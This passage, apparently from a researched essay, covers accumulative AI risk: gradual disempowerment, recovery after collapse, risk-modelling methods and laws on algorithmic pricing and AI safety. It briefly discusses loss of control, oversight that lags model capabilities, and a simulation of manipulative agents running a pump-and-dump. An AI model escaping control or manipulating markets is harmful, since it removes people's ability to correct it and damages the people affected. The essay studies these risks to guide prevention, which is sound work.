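The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables every safeguard or none, but in reality it might disable only two of the three. If half of the shared failures are of that kind, a more detailed formula in the NRC's handbook gives about 1.2%, still 12 times the figure for independent safeguards. The NRC considers the simpler model useful when there is little information about common causes, as is the case here. Nuclear analysts can estimate such figures from years of records on pumps and generators. Nobody has comparable records for newspapers, regulators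 and courts, so the 20% in this example is only an illustration. The example supports Bales's second claim in principle, since unrest, exhaustion and disinformation could each act as a common cause.

### When people push back

The calculation treats safeguards as fixed, but people can build new ones when they see the old ones failing. Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues in their work on gradual disempowerment, leave out this response. Their scenarios include feedback that worsens harm but none that limits it, and society moves towards disaster with little opposition.

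People would probably resist, as they have before. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks AI's opponents may organise better than the Luddites did, because many of the workers it displaces will be highly skilled professionals. Countries will also respond differently. The European Union, with stricter laws and stronger protection for workers, may absorb the shock better than the United States, so a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely. Predicting a catastrophe could also help prevent it by persuading people to act.

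Jedlička's criticism is fair to the perfect storm scenario, in which protests and riots only add to the damage. It is less fair to Kasirzadeh's general argument, in which local recoveries can occur while society's ability to correct itself gradually weakens. The two disagree about how long that ability would last.

People may also fail to resist because they don't notice what is happening. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that gradual harm has no single event to attract attention and is hard to trace to its cause. If someone becomes lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have caused the loneliness, the person may have turned to it because they were lonely, or both. They add that heavy use alone is not evidence of harm and that later events can correct a harmful pattern.

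Jedlička answers that people respond to what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. Customers who think a healthy bank is about to fail will withdraw their money and may bankrupt it. Similarly, workers may blame AI for layoffs that bad management caused. Resistance can therefore begin before researchers prove anything. But people who misunderstand the problem may demand a remedy that doesn't solve it.

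Resistance does not always reduce harm. Bales counts unrest as one way a polycrisis gets worse, while Jedlička counts it as a possible correction. Either could be right about a particular strike or protest. A protest helps if the government responds by changing the law, but if the government responds with force and the unrest spreads, society may become less able to deal with other problems. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that the Luddites had little lasting effect. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, because humanity's escape from every technological trap so far does not guarantee that it will escape the next one.

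### From severe to permanent

A disaster that kills millions is not existential if people eventually recover. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore separate the chance of a worldwide catastrophe from the chance that it leads to something permanent. They count three permanent outcomes: extinction, the loss of what people would need to rebuild civilisation, and the loss of people's influence over their own future. In simplified notation, their formula is

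existential risk = c(1 − q) + g

In this formula, c is the chance of a worldwide catastrophe, and q is the chance that, if one happens, people still avoid all three permanent outcomes. The last term, g, is the chance of reaching a permanent outcome without such a catastrophe, as might happen through gradual disempowerment. The formula is only a way of keeping track of probabilities, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't put numbers in it.

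An example with invented numbers shows what the accumulative argument adds. If c is 10%, q is 95% and g is zero, the existential risk is 0.5%. If AI's harms double c to 20%, the risk doubles to 1%. But Kasirzadeh and Bales argue that the same harms make recovery harder. If q also falls to 80%, the risk becomes 4%, eight times the original figure. How far q would fall is the least certain part of their case.

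Many civilisations have collapsed, and humanity has survived every time. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, and that Covid showed how quickly a local problem can become a global one. This is a good reason to doubt that a collapse would stay local, but a weaker reason to think it would be permanent, since the economies that Covid disrupted have largely recovered. A worldwide collapse would be harder to recover from because no unaffected country could send help, but recovery might still be possible. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failing to recover by a certain date does not prove that a loss is permanent. A society still in ruins after 50 years might rebuild within 200. Anyone who claims that a loss would be permanent therefore has to explain what would keep blocking recovery.

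### What could prevent recovery?

People might lose the skills they would need to manage without AI, and there is some direct evidence of this from medicine. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* describes a study of doctors who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Before they began using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. After AI had become routine, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it.

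The study covered 1,443 unaided examinations by 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The Decoder notes that it involved only one AI system and was observational, so something other than AI may have caused some of the decline. Experts have suggested that doctors should regularly practise without AI. If that works, the loss is reversible. Skills would be much harder to recover if a generation never learned them and the last people who could teach them had died. Nobody has shown that AI is causing such a loss.

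Dependence could also make recovery harder. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may have the legal right and the physical means to switch off an AI system, yet be unable to do so because it has no other way to keep an essential service running. The evidence here is mainly expert opinion. In *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, a specialist in food and water security warns that relying too heavily on any one technology reduces resilience. Farmers who follow an AI system's advice might lose the crop diversity and knowledge of local conditions they would need if the system failed. But the study does not measure how often this happens.

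Some people will also have an interest in keeping society dependent on AI. Jedlička expects companies and workers who earn their living from it to become a powerful group that defends it. Past investments and habits can also keep an arrangement in place when a better one exists. Still, people have replaced expensive infrastructure before. American railways used more than 20 incompatible track widths before the Civil War and later moved to a common standard. Dependence on AI would probably make recovery slow and expensive, but organisations can reduce the expense in advance by keeping backup systems and staff who know how to use them.

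Losing bargaining power would be more serious, because people need it to repair the other losses. Companies and governments may refuse to pay for retraining and backup systems unless workers and voters can put pressure on them. Workers' falling share of income is consistent with a loss of bargaining power, but it doesn't show that AI caused the loss or that the loss is permanent.

The loss could become permanent if those in power no longer needed anyone's cooperation, which has not yet happened under any government. Past uprisings have often succeeded because soldiers refused to fire on the crowd. Kulveit and colleagues expect that security forces equipped with AI could suppress a revolution, and Bales suggests that automated armies and surveillance could give autocrats unprecedented power. If they are right, Jedlička's examples of resistance are a poor guide, because the Luddites faced a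 government that still needed human soldiers and taxpayers.

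## How can a risk with no single source be modelled?

Kasirzadeh and Bales describe how a catastrophe could build up from many smaller harms, but not how likely it is or which change would do most to prevent it. Engineers and insurers build models to answer such questions. Their standard methods start from something that can fail, such as a valve, a borrower or a dangerous AI system. When many systems each work as intended but cause harm together, an analyst has to start from the connections between them.

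### What the usual methods miss

AI companies mostly look for danger one model at a time, testing, for example, whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Such tests suit misuse, because one capable model may be enough to do great harm, but they reveal much less about groups of models. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. Agents that run on similar models may fail on the same inputs, and agents that check one another's work may accept one another's mistakes.

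Suppose a country has ten lenders of equal size, and each uses an AI model that wrongly rejects 5% of sound businesses. Every business applies to three lenders at random. If the ten models make unrelated errors, the chance that all three lenders reject a sound business is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 12 in 100,000. Now suppose eight of the lenders use the same model, which wrongly rejects 5,000 of every 100,000 sound businesses. The chance that all three of a business's lenders use this model is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or 47%, so more than 2,300 of those 5,000 businesses cannot borrow from any of their three lenders. Testing any single model would show the same 5% error rate in both cases.

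Expected losses can also hide the risk of many agents failing together. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the share of the money they would lose and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this to an AI agent by multiplying the chance of a harmful action, its severity and the agent's "blast radius", or how much it can affect. If 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance per year of making a $1 million mistake, the expected loss is $10 million a year whether or not they err together. The yearly total will rarely exceed $20 million if the mistakes are unrelated. But if a shared flaw makes all the agents err at once, each year has a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss and a 99% chance of no loss.

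Fault trees can model a failure that depends on several components. An analyst starts with a defined failure, such as a hospital losing power, and works backwards to its causes. The hospital loses power if the grid fails and the backup generator also fails, and the generator fails if it has no fuel or will not start. Given the chance of each basic fault, the analyst can calculate the chance of a blackout, and can allow for shared causes with tools like the beta-factor model. But this method requires a precise definition of failure and a known set of links between the parts. Nobody has mapped all the links in an economy, and it is hard to say exactly when people have lost their influence over institutions.

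Fault trees also direct attention to broken parts, but a system can suffer a loss even when every component works properly, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out. Several other methods avoid some of these limits.

| Method | What the analyst needs | What the analyst gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway diagram | One scenario, with a source of harm, an event and a consequence | A flowchart that shows where someone could intervene |
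| System-theoretic process analysis | The losses to prevent, who controls what, and what information they have | Unsafe actions, and rules to prevent them |
| Causal loop diagram and scenario map | The main forces at work and their effects on one another | Loops that speed up or slow down change, and a set of possible futures |
| Agent-based simulation | Rules for how many simulated actors behave and interact | How often the whole system fails, and under what conditions |
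| Structured expert judgement | Separate estimates from many specialists | A range of probabilities, with reasons |

### Tracing a path to harm

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) draws a diagram for each of six risks. Each diagram starts with a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. Chin adds the event that releases the harm and its consequence, fills in the steps between them, and looks for places to interrupt the sequence. In the diagram for a biological attack, a developer releases a biological design tool, and a malicious person uses it to design, produce and release a pathogen. Developers could limit what the tool can do, and health authorities could limit the resulting pandemic.

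Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions:

- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether an AI system succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful
- whether the risk comes from people, AI or both
- whether it involves one agent or several
- whether the causes form a simple chain or include feedback and cascades
- whether the effects reach outsiders
- whether the harm is direct or a knock-on effect

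Chin classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents and plenty of feedback. In the diagram of this risk, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is AI displacing human labour, and the consequence is people losing their autonomy. Because people want capable AI, little can be done about the hazard itself, so most measures have to come later in the sequence, such as managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

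The format works less well when a harm has no single source. For wars that grow out of a race to develop AI, Chin lists the event as "Could be triggered by any event". The classifications are also debatable. Chin puts gradual loss of control among the risks that mainly affect those directly involved, although people who never use AI could also lose their jobs to it. Chin assigns no probabilities, and acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective and that each diagram covers only one scenario. For risks with feedback and cascades, Chin suggests system-theoretic process analysis.

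### Looking for unsafe interactions

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, treats safety as a problem of control. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts it to AI, describes the early steps. In full, an analyst does the following:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which states of the system could lead to them. STPA calls these states hazards, so the word has a different meaning from Chin's.
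2. Draw the system as a set of controllers and the things they control. A controller can be a person, an organisation or an algorithm. Arrows show what each controller can do and what feedback it receives.
3. Work out when each action would be unsafe.
4. Write scenarios that explain why a controller might act unsafely, and set constraints to prevent this.

In the third step, the analyst considers what would happen if a controller took an action, failed to take it, took it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon. For example, braking hard is safe on a dry road but dangerous on ice, even if the brakes work perfectly.

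*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) identifies eight hazards for advanced AI systems and turns them into constraints. One requires safeguards and oversight to always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. A company could violate this without any malfunction if an update let the model work alone for a day instead of an hour, but staff kept to the schedule of checks designed for the old version.

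System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can be useful for studying influence that nobody controls, even though it begins by identifying controllers, because its diagrams can show where control is missing. If no arrow runs from any person or organisation to the harmful outcome, or if the only controller receives no information about that outcome, the analyst has found a gap to fix. STPA does not estimate how likely the harm is.

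### Loops and scenarios

Control diagrams suit systems with recognisable controllers. Kilian is more concerned with social forces such as competition and distrust, and divides structural risks into three groups. Risks in the first group begin with social conditions. For example, software developers' habit of publishing their work freely might lead a government to build an open model into its defences without knowing about a critical flaw. Risks in the second begin with an AI system that changes society, such as one that ranks posts on social media. The third group is harmful feedback loops, as when rivals distrust each other's autonomous weapons and so build more of their own.

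An analyst can draw the weapons example as a causal loop diagram. Each arrow connects two quantities and carries a plus sign if they move in the same direction, or a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. More distrust leads to larger arsenals, which lead to more distrust. Both arrows are positive, so the loop reinforces itself. Suppose larger arsenals also lead to more inspections, and inspections reduce distrust. This second loop has one minus sign, so it counteracts changes in distrust. In general, a loop counteracts change if it has an odd number of minus signs and reinforces change otherwise.

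Kilian also worries about a slower loop, in which AI systems learn from decisions shaped by earlier AI advice, so people consider an ever narrower range of options. Part of the argument is that AI systems behave predictably if their inputs stay much the same. This is truer of a credit-scoring formula than of a chatbot, which may answer the same question differently each time.

A causal loop diagram does not show which loop will dominate. Scenario mapping deals with this by describing several futures instead of predicting one. In the weapons example, an analyst might plan for four futures by combining two uncertainties: whether rivals accept inspections and whether AI makes attacking easier than defending. Kilian recommends using scenario mapping with simulation, partly because people's behaviour can change abruptly. According to Kilian, all sides in the First World War had considered unrestricted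 submarine warfare unthinkable until Germany adopted it. A scenario exercise might have included this possibility, which a forecast based on navies' past behaviour would have missed.

### Simulating a society of agents

An agent-based simulation quantifies such loops. The analyst writes rules for many actors, runs the model repeatedly with different random events, and counts the outcomes. Ross and colleagues studied markets this way, as did Kohli. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) used the method to find how many harmful agents it takes to bring down societies of different sizes.

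The simulated societies had between 100 and 2,000 agents, which exchanged messages and traded in a shared market for 30 days. Most were ordinary investors with limited attention and different habits, such as following price trends or following other agents. In the main experiment, a few harmful agents ran a pump-and-dump scheme, talking up a share to sell it at an inflated price. A society counted as having collapsed if the harmful message spread widely while prices became severely distorted or trading became very difficult.

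Collapse was rare when there were few harmful agents, then became common over a narrow range. In a society of 100, there was an even chance of collapse when 4.7% of agents were harmful, or about five agents. In a society of 2,000, it took only 2.2%, but that was 44 agents. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to

N^0.78

where N is the size of the society. Doubling the society therefore raised the number needed by about 71%. A safety test on a small group could mislead in either direction. Someone who assumed that five harmful agents would also bring down the larger society would be too pessimistic, while someone who assumed it would take 4.7%, or 94 agents, would be too optimistic.

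Zhang and colleagues also varied how the agents in their simulation interacted. Doubling the average number of connections per agent, which let messages travel further, lowered the threshold for collapse by 1.7 percentage points. Making agents more inclined to follow what others told them hardly changed the threshold.

The harmful agents manipulated the market on purpose, so the experiment tested directed influence. But ordinary agents helped to do the damage, and researchers could study undirected influence by replacing the manipulators with well-meaning agents that share a mistake. Most agents followed fixed rules, and language models controlled only a few. The same pattern appeared when the researchers removed the language models, so it is weak evidence of how language models behave. The pattern also depended on the kind of manipulation. When harmful agents faked trading volume instead,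 no society collapsed, even when 12% of agents were harmful. Zhang and colleagues chose the cutoffs that define a collapse and do not present them as real-world thresholds, so 2.2% is not a warning level for any real market.

### One lending model, two methods

STPA and simulation show different things about the country where eight of ten lenders share a model. In STPA, the loss to prevent is that sound businesses close for lack of credit, and the hazard is that they cannot find a lender. The supplier controls the model, the lenders control the loans, and a regulator supervises the lenders.

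The control diagram shows that important feedback is missing. Lenders learn whether the businesses they lend to repay, but not whether the ones they reject would have repaid. A lender that wrongly rejects sound businesses therefore sees few unpaid loans and concludes that its model works well. The regulator gets the same reassuring figures from every lender. If the supplier reacts to bad economic news by sending all eight lenders a more cautious version of the model on the same day, thousands of businesses could lose credit at once, even though the software works as intended and everyone has followed the rules.

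One possible constraint that follows from this is for the supplier to update one lender at a time. Lenders could also approve a small random sample of the applicants they would otherwise reject, and see who repays. Somebody could count how many businesses are rejected by every lender. But STPA does not show how much damage to expect, or whether it would matter if seven lenders shared the model instead of eight.

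A very simple simulation can model such a risk. Suppose that when a business closes, it stops buying from others, which pushes one more sound business below the shared model's cutoff. That second business applies to three lenders at random and closes if all three use the shared model. If eight lenders share the model, the second business has a 47% chance of closing, so each closure causes an average of 0.47 more. The formula used for automatic selling in a market then gives a total of 1/(1 − 0.47), or about 1.9 closures for each initial one, including the first. The table also shows what happens if each closure endangers two other businesses.

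| Lenders sharing the model | Chance that all three lenders use it | Total closures if each endangers one business | Total closures if each endangers two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 8% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 7 of 10 | 29% | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 8 of 10 | 47% | 1.9 | 15 |
| 9 of 10 | 70% | 3.3 | No limit |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | No limit | No limit |

"No limit" means that closures continue until something outside the model stops them, such as emergency government loans. In the last column, one more lender adopting the model can turn a small problem into a national one. An analyst using only STPA could not see this tipping point.

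However, the simulation includes only what its author thought to put in, so nobody would discover from it that lenders learn nothing about the applicants they reject. It therefore makes sense to use STPA first to find out which interactions matter, then simulate those to estimate how much they matter. The simulation's results also depend heavily on how many businesses each closure endangers. With eight lenders sharing, raising that number from one to two increases the total from 1.9 to 15.

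### Asking experts

Researchers can ask specialists to estimate quantities that nobody has measured. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts, used the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates and reasons anonymously, read one another's answers, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming business as usual, and again assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions.

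Some of the risks in the survey are closely related to undirected influence. On average, experts gave competition between AI developers or states a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, or 7% with precautions. For the concentration of power and wealth, the figures were 18% and 11%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the survey team, suggests that guardrails on AI models may not be enough to solve such structural problems. Still, the experts evidently thought that practical measures could greatly reduce the risk from competition.

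The survey also covered "multi-agent risks", which include conflict, collusion and cascading failures among AI systems. Experts put the chance of catastrophe from these risks at 5% or more even with precautions. They disagreed about whether these were a separate category of risk. One described interactions between agents as more of a catalyst for other risks. Another feared that people would come to depend so heavily on a system of millions of agents that they couldn't switch it off to find out what was wrong.

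These percentages summarise opinions and are not measured frequencies. The survey notes that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The percentages also cannot be added together, because the combined risk depends on how the individual risks are related. With 18 risks that each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they all described the same catastrophe. The survey did not ask for a combined probability, and it warns that the risks are probably correlated.

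The survey also lacks a baseline without AI. In a comment on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo wondered whether experts would have given similar answers about all sources of risk, not just AI. If so, the experts might be associating AI with dangers that would exist without it.

Average severity can also hide the chance of catastrophe. In *Severity × Likelihood*, MIT FutureTech scores the five severity levels from 1 to 5 and weights them by probability. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, but so does one with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic. The probability of the worst level is therefore a better measure of catastrophic risk than the average.

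### Checking a model against the past

A model that reproduces a past crisis may still be wrong about its cause. Regulators disagreed about how much of the 1987 crash automatic selling explained, and a programmer could probably adjust a simulation based on either view until prices fell by 20%. A stricter test is to set the model's parameters using only data from before a crisis, then compare its predictions with what happened. The comparison should cover who sold and in what order, as well as how far prices fell. It should also include quiet years, to check whether the model predicts crashes that don't happen.

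Kohli's replays of 2008 and 2020 estimated what AI agents would have added to those crises. No real outcome exists to compare with those estimates, so the replays were not tests of this kind. For the lending example, a researcher could check whether businesses in earlier credit crunches were more likely to lose all their credit where most banks used the same scoring formula.

Reid and colleagues recommend combining simulations with data from real use, and testing in stages so that early mistakes do little damage. Their advice is for a single organisation that controls all its agents. Staged testing is harder for a whole country's lenders, because one lender can try a new model safely, but the harm in the example appears only once most lenders have adopted it.

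None of these methods can yet give a credible probability of catastrophe, partly because there are few events to learn from. People have used AI chatbots on a large scale for about four years without a catastrophe that killed a million people. If the annual probability is p, the chance of four such years is (1 − p)⁴. That chance falls below 5%, the usual statistical threshold, only when p is above 53%, so the record rules out only annual probabilities higher than that. Showing that the risk is below 1% a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and AI systems would not stay the same for that long.

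Any lower estimate therefore has to come from a model whose key numbers are mostly guesses. Nagaraj and Lee say the central open problem is fitting their model to data on markets and AI use. For now, models are more useful for comparing arrangements than for estimating the risk. In both columns of the lending table, five lenders sharing a model is safer than eight sharing one, though the size of the difference is very uncertain.

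Several kinds of data would make the estimates better:

- How many loans, trades or other decisions depend on each underlying model, and how often people overrule it.
- How often different systems make the same mistake. Researchers could give every lender's system the same anonymous applications, first under normal conditions and then with figures from a recession, and record which sound businesses they all reject. They could use the results to estimate the effective number of independent decision-makers.
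- What happens after an error, including how many suppliers suffer when a business closes and how long a lender needs to change models.
- Near misses, such as an update that briefly made many lenders reject the same applicants before somebody noticed.

Near misses are much more common than catastrophes, so researchers might collect enough of them within a few years to test a model. But they would also have to work out why those incidents stayed small. The reason may be incidental, like the wind in Perrow's chemical leaks, and a record of AI errors would leave it out.

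## Who is responsible, and what can governments do?

Better data might show that a system was dangerous, but not whose job it was to make it safer. For example, a market could crash because thousands of funds consulted similar AI models and all of them sold. Someone who lost a pension in the crash could hear a reasonable defence from everyone involved. The crash would have happened even if any one manager had held on, the supplier sold the product its customers asked for, and the regulator had checked that each fund managed its own risks.

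### Many hands

Government policies pass through so many officials that none seems answerable for the result. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) applied the idea to software, using the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers had left errors in its code, designers had omitted the mechanical safeguards of earlier models, and operators had grown used to dismissing obscure error messages.

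Those people made mistakes, but a wave of selling can happen without anyone making one. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give each seller a small share of the causal responsibility, such as 1/6 or 1/1,000, but that share doesn't determine what a manager should have done. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no noticeable difference alone. He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that raises the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. The torturers are plainly guilty, but they know what the group is doing, whereas a fund manager usually doesn't know what other funds' models recommend. If a regulator published how similar funds' trades were, ignorance would be a weaker excuse.

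### A shared duty to reform

The political theorist Iris Marion Young thought looking for culprits was the wrong response to such cases. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young describes Sandy, a fictional single mother who must leave her flat because the owner is selling the building. She can afford few flats within reach of her job, and when she finds one, she can't pay the deposit of three months' rent. Sandy and her children face homelessness, although everyone she dealt with treated her decently and obeyed the law. Young still considers this an injustice, because many ordinary decisions about housing, transport and work combine to put people like Sandy at risk.

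Young distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. Under liability, only those who wrongfully caused a past harm are responsible for it. Young's "social connection model" is forward-looking. People whose actions help to keep a structure going share a responsibility to change it, even if they have done nothing wrong, and they can meet it only by acting together. How much each should do depends on their power over the structure, how much they gain from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can act. In the selling wave, the supplier has a great deal of power, the funds earn fees, pension savers have a strong interest in reform, and an association of fund managers could act as a group.

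Critics of this kind of view object that a duty doesn't bind anyone if everyone shares it. Young lets people decide largely for themselves what to do, and thinks others may criticise those who do too little but should not treat them as guilty. Martha Nussbaum replies in the foreword to Young's book that someone who ignores a responsibility this year has done something wrong by next year.

Even managers who accept their duty may have good reason to wait. A fund that makes its own selling rules safer pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other fund, like a fishing company that limits its catch alone. A law that makes every fund change at once solves this problem, and Young's account helps explain why a government may impose such a law on companies that have done nothing wrong.

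### When victims sue

Most existing law on harm follows what Young calls the liability model. Someone who sues for damages usually has to show that the defendant was at fault and caused the loss.

Concentration can make fault harder to prove, because a bank that chose the same model as most other banks can cite industry practice as evidence that it took reasonable care. Courts don't have to accept this defence. In *The T. J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugs had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but the judge, Learned Hand, held that a whole industry could be careless.

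Courts have sometimes relaxed the rule about cause as well. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and nobody could tell whose pills her mother had taken. California's Supreme Court let her sue several large manufacturers, each of which would be liable in proportion to its share of the market. This solution suits a selling wave less well, because each manufacturer had allegedly sold a harmful drug, whereas each AI model might give its own clients sound advice and do damage only in combination with the others.

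Courts in the United States and England also rarely compensate people for purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness. A shopkeeper whose customers stopped spending after a crash would probably have no claim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims won't have to prove fault, but they will have to show that a particular product was defective, and they cannot claim for purely financial losses.

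### Price-fixing without a meeting

Price-fixing law can deal with harm across a whole market, but only if there was an agreement. The Sherman Act, the main American statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. The simulated pricing programs that learned to keep prices high without communicating had made no agreement in the ordinary sense.

The leading test of this requirement is the US government's case against RealPage, the largest supplier of software that recommends rents to American landlords. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the case. The software used confidential information from competing landlords, such as new leases and expected occupancy, to recommend a rent to each of them. The landlords had separate contracts with RealPage. The government argued that these contracts were unlawful agreements to share sensitive information and align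 prices, because RealPage and the landlords knew what the software was for. It also alleged that rules in the software, called guardrails, tended to push rents above the competitive level.

If these allegations are right, much of the influence was directed, because the supplier and its customers understood and wanted the result. The case therefore shows how broadly an agreement can be defined, but not how the law treats landlords who choose a popular product without knowing or caring who else uses it. In August 2025, a federal appeals court considered a case more like that, *Gibson v. Cendyn*. Hotels in Las Vegas had each licensed the same pricing software, which did not pool their confidential information. The court held that the licences did not unlawfully restrain trade.

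A judge approved RealPage's settlement in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026). With narrow exceptions, the software may no longer use competing landlords' confidential data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least a year old and doesn't come from active leases. The company may not stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation, and landlords who want to accept recommendations automatically must set the conditions themselves. A monitor will supervise the company for three years, or up to 18 months longer if the government thinks it necessary.

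Under the settlement, landlords can still all use RealPage. If RealPage's model overestimated demand everywhere, they could all raise rents at the same time. Requiring each landlord to set its own conditions may reduce this risk a little, since the same recommendation would no longer lead to the same rent in every building.

New York went further for rented homes with a law that took effect in December 2025, the first state ban of its kind, according to Multifamily Dive. The law applies to software with a "coordinating function". JD Supra's *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting* defines this as collecting rents or similar information from at least two landlords, processing it by computer, and making recommendations. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows these recommendations has made an "unlawful agreement", according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts S7882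 Prohibiting Algorithmic Coordination in Residential Rent-Setting*, even if they have not spoken to any other landlord.

RealPage has challenged the law in court. MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026) reports the state's argument that the law regulates anticompetitive conduct and doesn't restrict protected speech. The state also argues that landlords who follow recommendations from one source form a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which competitors each deal with a central company instead of directly with each other.

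California's law, AB 325, covers every industry and took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm broadly, as any method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence a price, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. But using one is illegal only as part of a conspiracy or similar agreement, or if someone coerces another business into adopting the recommended price. Mondaq notes that the law may therefore prohibit little that was previously legal. Its main effect may be to make lawsuits easier to bring, because a plaintiff no longer has to present facts that tend to rule out independent decisions by the defendants.

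Lawmakers had considered a much stronger rule. CalMatters' *AB 325* (2025) reproduces earlier drafts of the bill, one of which would have prohibited many businesses from using a common pricing algorithm if they knew, or should have known, that others also used it to set prices. That would have come close to banning correlated behaviour itself, and might have made a café owner liable for using a popular app. Another draft would have prohibited algorithms that used competitors' confidential data. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) thinks the removal of that ban shows that lawmakers feared a broad law would discourage innovation.

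### Proving that one model is dangerous

A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 depends even more on finding a single source of harm. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes what the government would have to prove before it could block a model:

- The risk is foreseeable and imminent.
- It involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people.
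- It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

The Commerce Department would have to make this case in federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours.

A crash like the one in 2010, which temporarily erased about $1 trillion, would be about a thousand times the financial threshold. But if thousands of funds caused it by following similar advice, it would not meet the third condition, because no model would have escaped and nobody would have attacked anything. Harms that build up over decades would not count as imminent. Blocking one model might not help either, if its users could switch to a rival that made the same mistakes. Anthropic's framework from June 2026 has similar omissions. Quartz (2026) reported that it listed four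 catastrophic risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and AI that speeds up AI development.

Critics attacked the bill for other reasons. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill would be much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. Anthropic also promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws. Stricter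 evaluators and an easier way to block a model would help with dangerous individual models, but they would do little about harm that many acceptable models cause together.

### Rules that do not need a culprit

Other laws start from the importance of a product or service, and impose duties on whoever runs it before anyone has done wrong.

| Rule | What it applies to | Main requirements | Status |
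|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | The most capable general-purpose AI models | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Duties began in August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Developers of those models that choose to sign | Follow a documented process for assessing and reducing risks | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
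| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess systemic risks every year, reduce them, pay for an independent audit | In force for the first large platforms since August 2023 |
| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers to finance that the Treasury designates | Map dependencies, test resilience, report incidents | Rules began in January 2025, with no supplier designated a year later |
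| US market-wide circuit breakers | All trading in American shares | Pause or end trading after large falls | In force, and used four times in March 2020 |

The AI Act covers systemic risk but defines it differently from finance, where the term means that trouble in some parts of a system spreads until the whole stops working. In the Act, it means a risk that is specific to the most powerful general-purpose models and has a large effect on the EU because of a model's reach or its foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model is powerful enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also consider how widely businesses use a model, so the Act takes some account of dependence.

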